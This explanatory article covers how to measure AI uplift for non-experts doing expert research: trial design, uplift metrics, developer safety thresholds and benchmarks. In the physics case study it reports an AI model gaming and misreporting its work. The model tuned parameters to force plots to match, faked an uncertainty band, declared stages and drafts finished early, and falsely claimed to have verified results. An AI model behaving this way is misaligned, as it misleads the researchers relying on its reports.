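# Measuring how far AI agents let non-experts do expert-level scientific research

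## The question and its terms

Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with an AI system and what the same person would achieve without it. Researchers apply the word mostly to language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, and to agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on the results. In science, the hardest question about uplift is whether an agent lets people with no training in a field produce work that a trained researcher in that field would accept as competent. AI developers have written thresholds for this kind of uplift into their safety policies. Laboratories and funders also want an answer.

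In an invented case, a retired accountant keeps the records of a local bird society, which include thirty years of spring counts from the same forty meadows. She has never studied ecology or statistics. She gives the files to an agent and asks whether earlier mowing explains the fall in skylarks. A few hours later, she has a manuscript. The agent has matched the counts to weather records, fitted a model that allows for differences between meadows, drawn the figures and written up the methods. She sends the paper to a regional ornithology journal, and the editor accepts it after one round of revisions.

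The acceptance letter alone does not show that the agent enabled her to do an ecologist's work, because it leaves out what she would have done with the same files and no agent. She might have put them back in the drawer, drawn a chart in a spreadsheet, worked through an online statistics course, or written to the nearest university, where a doctoral student could have done the analysis in a week and put her name on it. How much the agent added depends on which of these would have happened, and nobody saw any of them happen. This unseen alternative is called the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI system but with whatever other help the person would have had.

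### Uplift as a difference between two outcomes

Statisticians write the problem down in terms of potential outcomes. Let Y be a score for the result, say the mark out of 100 that a panel of ecologists would give the manuscript. Before she starts, the accountant has two possible marks, one for the case in which she uses the agent and one for the case in which she does not. Her uplift on this task is

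Y(with AI) − Y(without AI)

and it can be positive, zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "uplift" a misnomer for this reason, since some studies find no improvement from access to an AI system.

Only one of the two marks ever comes into existence. If she uses the agent, repeating the task without it will not recover the other mark, because by then she has read the agent's analysis. The reverse order fails too: a week of struggling with the files would teach her things that help once the agent arrives. A fresh dataset for the second attempt gets round the memory but brings in a different task, which may be easier or harder. (Experimenters do sometimes put the same people through both conditions, in random order and over many tasks. That yields an average over tasks, and the missing mark stays missing.)

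The usual solution is to estimate the average uplift instead of each person's. In a randomized controlled trial, the experimenter recruits perhaps two hundred people like the accountant and randomly assigns each of them to work with or without the agent. Because assignment doesn't depend on who is clever or patient, the two groups should differ, apart from luck, only in whether they have the agent. The average uplift equals the average of everyone's Y(with AI) marks minus the average of everyone's Y(without AI) marks, and each group provides an estimate of one of those averages. The experimenter still can't tell how much each person gained. If the group with the agent scores ten points higher, everyone may have gained ten points, or one person in ten may have gone from 0 to 100 while the rest gained nothing.

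Most studies in this area take that form. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies, 15 of which were randomized trials comparing people who had access to a language model with a control group. The median study had 110 participants, the smallest fewer than 20, and the largest nearly 5,000. These trials measure the effect of access to a model, so the average includes people who had access but didn't use it. The method also relies on the AI system staying the same during the study and on "without AI" having a definite meaning, and the practitioners reported trouble with both.

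### Person, agent, and person with agent

Paskov and colleagues observe that current evaluations largely compare AI systems with each other. Much of the evidence about AI and research does not compare assisted people with unassisted people. Some comparisons do include people, but in different ways that are easy to confuse.

Suppose the panel marks four manuscripts on the skylark question (the marks are invented, and each represents a group average). The accountant alone gets 20, and a trained ecologist alone gets 75. The agent gets 60 when given the files and the question but no further help. The accountant working with the agent gets 55.

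The uplift is 35 points, the difference between 55 and 20. The agent's solo score, its result with no human helping during the run, is 60. Comparing it with the human baseline of 75 helps in judging whether the agent could replace an ecologist. Comparing 55 with 60 shows how the accountant affected the agent's work. In this example she made the paper worse, perhaps by telling the agent to drop every meadow with a gap in its records.

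A simple identity connects the figures:

uplift = (assisted − agent alone) + (agent alone − unassisted)

which here is 35 = −5 + 40. The solo score is therefore evidence about uplift, but it does not settle it. It marks the level that a person could reach by handing over the task and leaving the result untouched, and people may do better or worse than that. Uplift also depends on who is using the agent. If the ecologist works with the same agent and gets 80, her uplift is 5 points, a seventh of the accountant's, although the agent's solo score has not moved.

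OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, allows for both kinds of evidence in its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A threshold in the policy can describe what a system might help a person do or what it might do on its own. OpenAI would consider the most severe threshold for biology crossed if a model enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if a model connected to laboratory equipment completed the whole engineering cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. A trial with assisted experts would provide evidence about only the first condition.

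### Chat models, agents and harnesses

How much the accountant has to do herself depends on the kind of AI system she uses. A chat model only returns text, so it might have written her a correct analysis script, but she would have had to install the software, run the script, paste back the error messages and work out which numbers in the output mattered. An agent runs the script, reads the error and tries again. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described this change in February 2026, when it announced the third version of its safety policy. It said that language models were "essentially chat interfaces" at the time of the first version, in September 2023, but can now browse the web, write and run code, use computers and take multi-step actions autonomously. An agent therefore does much of the work on which a novice would once have got stuck, but she still has to make the request and decide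 whether to believe the result.

The model itself still produces only text. The software around it, the harness (or scaffold), turns that text into action. When the model writes a command, the harness executes it, adds the output to the record of the task and calls the model again. The loop runs until the model declares the task finished or the harness stops it. A harness typically has these parts:

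- tools, meaning the actions open to the model, such as web search, running code or querying a database
- memory, usually notes and files that preserve earlier work when the record of the task grows too long for the model to take in at once
- instructions, the standing text that tells the model how to proceed and what a finished result looks like
- checking steps, for instance automatic tests on the code, or a second model that reviews the draft
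- a budget of time, steps or money

Because all of these affect the result, "with AI" in the definition of uplift means with a particular model, harness and budget. A study that names only the model describes only part of the treatment.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance, and they do not always put in enough. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, according to the public history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). These included best-of-N (drawing several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before it answers). Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models as a result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, takes a more cautious general position.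 It treats a one-time test of a model as a lower bound on what people may later get out of it, because harnesses and elicitation keep improving.

### What expert-level research consists of

Work is expert-level if a trained researcher in the field would accept it as competent. That standard covers several abilities. A person or machine may have some without the others, and some are much easier to test.

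Knowledge is the easiest to test. An ecologist knows that skylarks nest on the ground and that mowing in May destroys their nests, and an examiner can write questions about this with an answer key. Paskov and colleagues note that multiple-choice tests give a structured measure of performance but often leave out how people interact with the system, and that benchmark scores alone are poor predictors of real effects.

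Execution means turning a plan into finished work, such as by cleaning the counts, fitting the model and drawing the figures. A computer can score execution when the task has a known answer, by checking that the code passes its tests or reproduces the right number. When several analyses would be defensible, as with the skylarks, expert graders have to read the work, and they may disagree.

Hands-on skill includes telling a skylark from a meadow pipit at a distance and keeping a cell culture free of contamination. The outcome is often easy to see, such as whether the culture grows. Tests of hands-on skill are rare because a laboratory, materials, supervision and weeks of participants' time are expensive.

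Choosing a research problem is hard to test. There is no answer key for whether mowing dates were the right thing to study, competent ecologists could disagree about it, and a question's value may become clear only years later. Tests normally give participants a problem that someone else has chosen, so they don't measure this part of research.

The remaining task is judging the results. Suppose that in 2009 the bird society moved its counts from dawn to mid-morning, when the birds are harder to detect. Part of the apparent decline would then come from the change in time. An ecologist would ask about changes of method before fitting a model. The accountant remembers the change but doesn't know that it matters, and the agent, which has only the spreadsheet, may never ask about it. A tester can plant an error like this one and record whether the participant finds it. The score then covers only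 planted errors, which the tester knows in advance, while the errors in real research are unknown.

Tests therefore measure knowledge and computer-based execution best, but someone could score highly on both and still publish the skylark paper with the wrong conclusion.

### Who wants to know

The most exact statements of the question come from AI developers, who have to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject.

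OpenAI set its own threshold in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* at a model that can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, enabling them to create known biological or chemical threats. It repeated the wording in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its official framework under California's law on frontier AI. The wording may change, because Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

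These two thresholds concern somewhat different people. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic *relevant* technical background, so a biology graduate qualifies and the accountant does not. Anthropic's wording would also include a physics graduate. In ordinary usage, a novice is someone without training in the task's field, whatever their other skills, and many such people meet neither definition. A trial that recruited only complete beginners might therefore find no uplift from a model that crosses either threshold.

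The counterfactuals also differ. OpenAI compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Anthropic sets no date for its known-weapons threshold, but for novel weapons it compares with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The baseline year matters because uplift over the tools of 2021 accumulates with each generation of models, while the same agent may add almost nothing over last year's model. Experimenters also cannot give a control group the internet as it was in 2021.

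Neither company's wording specifies how many of these people must succeed, or how often. This is a practical problem because average uplift can hide large differences between individuals. If one person in a hundred goes from certain failure to building a working weapon, the average barely changes, even though the thresholds are meant for exactly that case.

Other thresholds concern people who are already skilled. For novel weapons, Anthropic imagines a well-funded team with recent PhDs from leading programmes using a model in place of a specialist who is one of perhaps only hundreds in the world. For AI research, OpenAI's threshold is an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to what they had in 2024.

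Anthropic's threshold for automated research is not strictly a threshold for uplift. Anthropic would consider it met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, which compares agents with people. AI progress at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, would also meet it. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input may not bring twice the progress. In Anthropic's example, a field that normally improves ninefold in a year would have to improve about 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one. For now the company evaluates models only on AI research, partly because that domain probably suits current systems, so the findings may overstate what agents can do in ecology or chemistry.

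In November 2026 Anthropic announced in a filing that it had met this threshold. According to the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026), the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The decision therefore does not measure what any researcher gained from the models now in use.

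Laboratories and science funders are interested in productivity. The head of a laboratory may want to know whether agents are a better use of money than another doctoral student, and a funder may want to know whether people outside the usual departments can now do work worth paying for. Both care about how typical users do under ordinary conditions, compared with using today's tools. A safety team has to consider a determined attacker who has found a good harness, and seven of the 16 studies in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues dealt at least partly with that kind of misuse. If a trial finds a modest average gain among ordinary users, that may be all the head of the laboratory needs to know, but it doesn't show how much an agent would help such an attacker.

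## How uplift is turned into a number

The accountant scored 20 alone and 55 with the agent. Her uplift can be stated as a gain of 35 points, a ratio of 2.75, or 64% of the gap between her unaided mark and the ecologist's 75. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and on real data the choice between them can change which of two gains ranks as larger.

### Measures of the same gain

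Many trials reduce each attempt to a success or a failure. Write p₀ for the share of people who succeed without AI and p₁ for the share who succeed with it. The common measures are:

- difference in success rate: p₁ − p₀
- ratio of success rates: p₁ / p₀
- odds ratio: [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]
- ratio of times: time without AI / time with AI
- share of the novice-expert gap closed: (assisted novice − novice) / (expert − novice)

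If AI raises the success rate from 5% to 17%, the difference is 12 percentage points, or twelve more successes for every hundred people who try. This difference has a ceiling. If 90% of people succeed unaided, AI can add at most 10 points. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had this problem, because its volunteers without AI mostly completed the laboratory protocol anyway.

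In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer the ratio as the main measure for safety tests. It is easy to read, since 1 means no gain and 5 means five times the performance. It also has no units, so they argue that it allows comparisons between studies that score performance on different scales. This works only if the scales have a true zero. If the ecologists on the panel marked manuscripts from 100 to 200 instead of from 0 to 100, the accountant's scores for the same work would be 120 and 155 instead of 20 and 55. The difference would still be 35, but the ratio would drop from 2.75 to 1.29.

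A ratio also doesn't show the starting rate. In an example from *What's the Risk*, a guide to medical statistics, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 45% to 90% both give a ratio of 2, but the first adds 1 case per thousand people and the second adds 450.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. Odds ratios are common because logistic regression, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. They are close to the ratio of rates when success is rare but differ more from it as success becomes common. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives the example of a drug trial in which 85% of treated patients and 70% of the others survive. The ratio of survival rates is 1.2, but the odds ratio is 2.4, and anyone who mistakes it for a ratio of rates will think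 the drug more than doubles the chance of survival. According to *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, careful wording does not prevent this mistake, because people naturally read an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities.

### A worked example from biology

The same ambiguity affects a prominent result on novices. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. That is a difference of 12 points, a ratio of 3.4 and an odds ratio of about 3.9:

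(0.17 / 0.83) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 3.9

The paper's headline figure is that assisted novices were 4.16 times "more accurate". This is very probably an odds ratio, because the results section gives it an "odds-ratio confidence interval" of 2.63 to 6.87. The reported rates don't give exactly 4.16, but rounding could explain the difference, as rates of 4.8% and 17.3% would give an odds ratio of 4.15. A reader who takes the wording literally and multiplies 5% by 4.16 gets 21%, about four points more than the assisted novices achieved.

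The measures can differ more on two of the individual tests, one on virology and one on handling human pathogens. The last four columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Unassisted novices | Assisted novices | Experts | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 22.6 points | 5.4 | 7.1 | 1.32 |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 30.9 points | 4.0 | 6.1 | 1.50 |

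The models helped more on virology when uplift is measured by ratio or odds ratio, but more on pathogens when it is measured by difference or gap closed. Zhang and colleagues describe the pathogen test as the most extreme case and cite its roughly fourfold rise, but the virology score rose more than fivefold.

The gap closed on the virology test is

(0.277 − 0.051) / (0.222 − 0.051) = 0.226 / 0.171 ≈ 1.32

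A value of 0 would mean that AI made no difference, and a value of 1 would mean that novices with AI matched the experts. A value above 1 means that novices with AI outscored the experts. Here, their gain was about a third larger than the gap between novices without AI and experts. A negative value would mean that AI made the novices do worse.

The novices outscored the experts on one set of questions under unequal conditions, which does not make them better virologists. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no language models, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. If more time had lifted the experts from 22% to 30%, the same novices would have closed 91% of the gap instead of 132%. The measure is also unstable when experts barely beat unassisted novices. If the experts had scored 6.1%, one point above the unassisted novices, the novices with language models would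 have closed about 2,300% of the gap, and the result would mainly have shown that the test does not separate experts from novices.

### Average gains and thresholds

An average does not show who gained, so it cannot show how many people reach a fixed standard. Suppose an editor accepts papers that score at least 70, and a hundred non-experts each write one with the agent, scoring 55 on average. If they all score 55, the editor accepts none of the papers, but if half score 90 and half score 20, the editor accepts fifty.

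The same problem arises inside a single project. A project with several necessary steps succeeds only if every step does, and if the steps are independent, their chances multiply. With five steps that each succeed 60% of the time, the whole succeeds 8% of the time:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

If an agent raises the success rate of each of the five steps from 60% to 72%, the chance of completing all five rises from about 8% (0.60⁵) to 19% (0.72⁵), an increase of about two and a half times. A trial of only one step would give a ratio of 1.2 and miss most of the effect.

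If one of the five steps does not improve, the success rate for the whole project reaches 16% instead of 19%. Even if the agent made the other four steps certain, the project could not succeed more than 60% of the time. This limit is much lower when the unimproved step is hard. Suppose novices succeed at a hands-on laboratory step 5% of the time, with or without the agent, while the agent raises their success rate on each of the other four steps from 60% to 100%. The average success rate per step rises from 49% to 81%, but the success rate for the whole project rises only from under 1% to 5%. If nobody can do the laboratory step, the uplift on the whole project is zero, however much the other steps improve.

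The steps of a real project are rarely independent. Somebody who is careful with the data is probably careful with the statistics too. If the same 60% of people passed all five steps, the project would succeed 60% of the time, compared with 8% if the steps were independent. People also retry steps that fail. Allowing one retry per step raises the chance of passing each step from 60% to 84%, and the chance of passing five independent steps from 8% to 42%. Retrying only helps if the person notices that a step has failed, which a novice may not.

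Safety evaluators must also decide how large a measured gain has to be to count as serious, and the answer depends on the measure they choose. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, proposes that a gain in scores on written plans must be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's range. A success rate has a range of 100 percentage points, so a rise from 5% to 17% would be large enough. Vaccaro and colleagues use ratios, and give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial should be able to detect. The rise from 5% to 17% is a 3.4-fold gain, which is smaller than that.

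The conclusions reverse when successes are rare. If AI raised the success rate of a dangerous project from 0.1% to 0.9%, the difference would be 0.8 percentage points, far below a 10-point threshold, but the ratio would be 9. Out of 10,000 people who tried, 90 would succeed instead of 10. For a harm on that scale, the ratio gives the better warning, though the two rates would be more informative than either summary.

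### Faster work and different work

A trained researcher could usually finish the task without AI, so studies of skilled people tend to measure how long it takes. For a single fixed task, the ratio of the times with and without AI is a simple measure. It is much less simple over a working week, because people change what they do when some of their tasks take less time.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, separates three measures in *Task Substitution and Uplift*. Uplift on old tasks takes the work a person did before AI and divides the time it took then by the time it would take now. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the work the person does now. Uplift in value compares what the person's whole output is worth before and after. In the companion note *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) express the two time measures as

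uplift on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰

uplift on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹

where t is the time a task takes, x is how much of it the person does, 0 means before AI, 1 means after, and Σ adds up all the tasks.

The speed-up from AI depends on whether it is calculated from the work a researcher did before AI or the work she does with it. For example, a researcher might work 100 hours a month and use an AI tool that makes plotting ten times faster and nothing else faster. She used to spend 10 hours a month on plotting and now spends 50. Her old month's work would take 90 + 1 = 91 hours with AI, a speed-up of 100 / 91, or about 1.1. Her new month's work would take 50 + 500 = 550 hours without AI, a speed-up of 550 / 100, or 5.5.

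The difference between them comes from the quantities. She now produces fifty times as many plots as before, and the hours she spends on everything else have fallen from 90 to 50. Whether she is 5.5 times as productive depends on how much the extra plots are worth.

METR shows that, under certain assumptions, uplift in value lies between the two time measures. With AI, she could repeat her old mix of work and do more of it in the hours saved, so the value of her work must rise by a factor of at least 1.1. Without AI, she could have produced 1/5.5 as much of her new mix. She chose her old mix instead, presumably because it was worth more, so value cannot have risen by more than a factor of 5.5. METR assumes that she spends her time where it creates the most value, that she knows how much AI speeds up each task, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The first assumption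 fails if, for example, she makes plots because plotting has become fun.

Pinning down a value between 1.1 and 5.5 takes a further assumption about how well one kind of work substitutes for another. Kwa (2026) uses a standard formula from economics for this in a note on researchers at Anthropic:

U = [β·g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here U is the uplift in value, g is the speed-up on the faster task, β is the share of time that task took before the speed-up, and σ measures how easily more of that task makes up for less of the other work. In the plotting case, β is 0.1 and g is 10. If she allocates her hours well, the rise in plotting from 10% to 50% of her time implies a σ of about 1.95. U is then about 1.85, so the tenfold speed-up in plotting slightly less than doubles the value of her work.

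The gain is far smaller if extra plots cannot substitute for other work. When a paper needs a fixed number of plots for each experiment, faster plotting does not shorten the experiments. Even instant plotting would only cut her old month's work from 100 hours to 90, a speed-up of 1.11.

Kwa runs the calculation in the other direction, from output to value. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and σ is 1, the formula reduces to 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research output. The result changes little for σ between 0.5 and 2. It is more sensitive to the value of the extra code, because AI may write longer code for the same function, and people may now write programs they would not have bothered with before. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and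 he notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling. The estimate is for AI research, where coding may be half the job, a much larger share than it would be for a field ecologist.

METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. As an example, Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them builds personal apps with a coding agent. Apps that would once have taken him months now take minutes, but he had hardly ever tried to build them before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him. When x⁰ is close to zero and x¹ is large, uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any factor.

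Anyone who asks researchers how much faster AI makes them has to specify which tasks. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median answer was a factor of 3 for speed but only 1.4 to 2 for value, depending on the question's wording.

### The measure for non-experts

Using time raises a more basic problem for the accountant. She could not have done the skylark analysis without AI, so there is no t⁰, the time the task takes without AI, to use in the ratio. If the years she would need to train as an ecologist were counted as t⁰, the ratio would run into the thousands and depend mostly on how much training was included. The measure on old tasks excludes the analysis because she had never done one, and the measure on new tasks can't be calculated because its numerator is missing.

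Comparing times only among people who finish can hide the benefit of AI. Suppose that 5 of 100 unassisted novices complete an analysis, in 10 hours on average, and that 40 of 100 assisted novices complete it, in 12 hours on average. Dividing the unassisted time by the assisted time gives 0.83, which would suggest that AI slowed people down. But the 5 who finished without AI were probably the most able in their group, and the 40 who finished with it include many who would otherwise have failed.

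Uplift should be measured by comparing the share of novices whose finished work meets the standard of a trained researcher with and without AI, under the same time limit. The work should cover the whole project, since a gain on one step may disappear in the rest. Studies should report both rates and their difference, which can be calculated even when nobody succeeds unaided. For example, a rise from 0% to 30% is an uplift of 30 percentage points.

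The ratio can't be calculated when nobody in the control group succeeds, because it divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues accept an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has made a previously incapable person capable. The flag has some merit as a warning, but one success among 200 assisted novices would raise it just as 150 would. A control group with no successes also doesn't show that the task is impossible without AI. If none of 50 unassisted people succeed, the true success rate could still be nearly 6%.

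A useful second figure is the share of the gap between novices and experts that AI closes, provided experts attempt the same task under the same conditions. If experts succeed 60% of the time and AI raises novices' success rate from 0% to 30%, it closes half the gap. This figure compares the groups' success rates, not individual skill.

An uplift figure also needs to be reported with the conditions under which it was measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that leading AI organisations define uplift in contradictory ways, and offers a template for stating a result: who did what, with which access to AI, with what effect and margin of error, compared with what, and over what period. For an invented trial with 100 people in each group, the statement might be: "Among adults with no training in ecology, access to a named agent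 for eight hours raised the share of acceptable analyses from 2% to 30%, a difference of 28 points (95% confidence interval 19 to 37), compared with eight hours of ordinary web search."

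## The graduate student as a yardstick

Measuring how much of the gap between novices and experts an agent closes requires a score for the experts. In discussions of AI and science, the expert used for comparison is often a graduate student.

Professors find the comparison natural because they already use it to plan work. Someone who has supervised twenty doctoral students knows which tasks a beginner can take on, roughly how long they take and how much of the result needs checking. AI companies use job titles in a similar way. OpenAI aimed to build a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In September 2026 the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built the intern.

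The phrase "first-year level" is ambiguous, though. It may mean only that a model can pass the courses that first-year students take. It may mean that the model can finish a first research project, one that a supervisor has specified in advance and checks along the way. Or it may mean that the model will learn fast enough to work alone in a few years, as an admissions committee expects of the students it accepts. The committee can treat good exam results as evidence of the other two abilities because people who have one tend to have the others. A model, however, may pass every exam in the department and still be unable to finish a project. It also doesn't get better at research by doing it, unless somebody changes its instructions, stores notes for it or trains a new version.

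### A supervised project in physics

Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, tested whether a model could finish a supervised project and described the experiment in an essay published by Anthropic in March 2026. In his department, first-year theory students (G1s) mostly take classes. Second-year students (G2s) get a well-defined project that is sure to succeed, often a follow-up to an earlier paper, with known methods and a clear end point. More advanced students (G3+) choose their own direction, decide which approximations matter, and sometimes discover that the original question was wrong. Models could already do the coursework, so Schwartz chose a second-year problem. He reasoned that if a model failed where the supervisor could check every step, it would certainly fail at work that needs creativity and judgment.

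The problem concerns the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. Physicists summarise the shape of the spray in a single number, the C-parameter, and use the theory of the strong nuclear force to predict how often each value occurs. They normally calculate the prediction as a series of corrections, each smaller than the last. At C = 3/4 the distribution has a kink, called the Sudakov shoulder, where the corrections stop shrinking and the calculation produces a spike with no physical meaning. Physicists remove the spike by resummation, which adds up the terms that cause it from the whole series at once.

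Schwartz first asked all the leading models to write the entire paper from one prompt, and all of them failed. He then supervised one of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. His rules let him type only text prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini if they had also come from text prompts alone.

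Claude, GPT and Gemini each drafted a plan, and he had them merge the drafts into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude took the tasks one at a time and wrote a summary file for each so that it could look up the results later. The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours and needed watching from the start, because Claude reported that it was ready for the second stage after seven of the 14 tasks in the first. By the end of the third day it had completed 65 tasks and written a professional-looking 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.

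When he read it, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match where theory and simulation disagreed, instead of finding the error. Corrections continued for several days, until further requests to double-check turned up nothing new. Claude had also faked the uncertainty band around the predicted distribution in the main plot, though the plot looked excellent. He had asked for a band that combined three standard sources of uncertainty, but Claude left one out because it made the band too wide, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

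The most serious error was at the beginning of the paper, in the factorization formula, which splits the calculation into parts that a physicist can work out separately. Every later result depended on it. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz didn't notice the error at first. He needed hours to establish that it was wrong. Once he named the faulty part in a short prompt, Claude derived the correct version and redid the calculations that followed from it.

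He also had to tell Claude which cross-checks to run, although they are standard in the field. Claude then finished each one in around five minutes, while a student who did not know how to do the check might have taken two weeks. GPT and Gemini also checked the detailed calculations, and GPT solved the hardest integral, but in a few places all three models missed terms that he found himself.

The project took the last two weeks of December 2025 and went through 110 drafts. The paper came out on 5 January 2026, and Schwartz considers it a valuable contribution, with a new factorization theorem and predictions that experiments can test. He judged that models had reached the first-year level around August 2025, when GPT-5 could do the coursework, and the second-year level by December, with Claude Opus 4.5. What he calls blunt extrapolation would put them at the level of a PhD or a postdoc around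 March 2027.

The second-year rating holds in that Claude finished a well-specified project under close supervision, but it is a poor guide to how the model would behave in other respects. Claude faked an uncertainty band, for which a student would face a misconduct inquiry. Schwartz remarks that a student would never have produced a complete draft after three days and called it perfect. A student would also have been far slower at every check. As for learning, Schwartz wrote rules against skipping steps into Claude's standing instructions, and found that such instructions helped a little, but not enough, with its false claims of having verified something.

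### Two weeks compared with what?

Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him and a second-year student one to two years. Alone and without AI, he would have needed three to five months. Dividing each by the two weeks he spent with Claude gives very different speed-ups:

- compared with working alone: about 6.5 to 11
- compared with working with a student: about 26 to 52

By his own summary, Claude made his research ten times faster, which is close to the top of the first range. Elsewhere in the essay he compares the two weeks with "the usual year", which would be a factor of 26. The second comparison gives a larger number because a professor working with a beginner is slower than one working alone.

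All of this is calendar time, and a department may care more about the professor's hours. Suppose he put 60 hours into the two weeks, and that supervising a student takes one hour a week (both figures are invented). Over a year or two, the student's project would have taken 52 to 104 hours of his time, so the speed-up in his own time would be between 0.9 and 1.7. The project would also have given the student much of a physicist's training, which none of these ratios include.

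The estimates come from one person looking back on one project. He had picked a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so the AI saved him time but gave him roughly zero uplift, if uplift means a higher chance of producing acceptable work.

His expertise also helped produce the paper. *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026) describes the problem as an ideal testing ground for a general method that he had developed with two colleagues, so he was supervising an application of his own work. He questioned a term containing ln 3 that looked wrong to him, recognised that the uncertainty band was fake and knew which checks to demand. Without him, the attempt from a single prompt failed. With the accountant in his place, the result would probably have resembled the draft from the third day, which looked professional and which she would have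 had little reason to doubt. The experiment is good evidence that a model could speed up a leading specialist in December 2025, but it did not directly measure what the same model would have done for anybody else.

### CritPt and the level of a beginning student

Researchers can't repeat a project like this for every new model, and no two supervisors would run it the same way. CritPt (short for Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test) is meant to test similar work in a form a computer can mark. It contains 71 challenges, each meant to resemble a small research project, and 190 checkpoints, which are simpler tasks taken from the challenges. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) report that the physicists involved consider the challenges about as hard as the warm-up exercises a hands-on supervisor might give junior graduate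 students.

More than 50 physicists at 30 institutions wrote the problems from their own research. Some problems change the set-up of a published result, as a follow-up project would. Others apply a known method to a system where that is far from routine, or ask for an intermediate step that a paper left out. The problems are unpublished, and the physicists designed them so that a web search would not turn up the answers. Guessing is a particular danger in physics because elegant results so often come out as 0, 1/2 or π, so the physicists looked for quantities with awkward answers, such as decimals to several places or long formulas. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, expert review took more than 40 hours per challenge on average, or over 2,800 hours for the whole set.

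To grade an answer, the system puts it into a block of code in a standard format, and a script compares it with the stored solution. The script accepts numbers within a tolerance set by the experts, uses a symbolic algebra program to check whether formulas are equivalent, and runs functions on test cases. Only the final answer counts, so a model gets no credit for a sound derivation with a mistake in the last line, and full credit for a bad derivation that reaches the right answer. The solution to one challenge is public, and the solutions to the other 70 are private.

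At launch, the best model without tools was GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, which solved 5.7% of the challenges. With a code interpreter and web search, it solved 12.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 9.1% in an early independent run reported by The Decoder. By late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on the original problems, 35.7%, according to *CritPt Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. That run also used no harness, so comparing it with the 5.7% is fairer than comparing it with the 12.6%.

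The original problems had faults, and the CritPt team has since released a second version that corrects errors, typos and underspecified statements. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company runs it: models get a code tool, no internet access and up to 50 turns per problem. When the second version came out, seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts, so each of them must have scored at least 43% on the full set. Part of the difference from the original scores could come from the corrections and the code tool, with no improvement in the models' physics. (Harnesses that coordinate several agents complicate the comparison further.)

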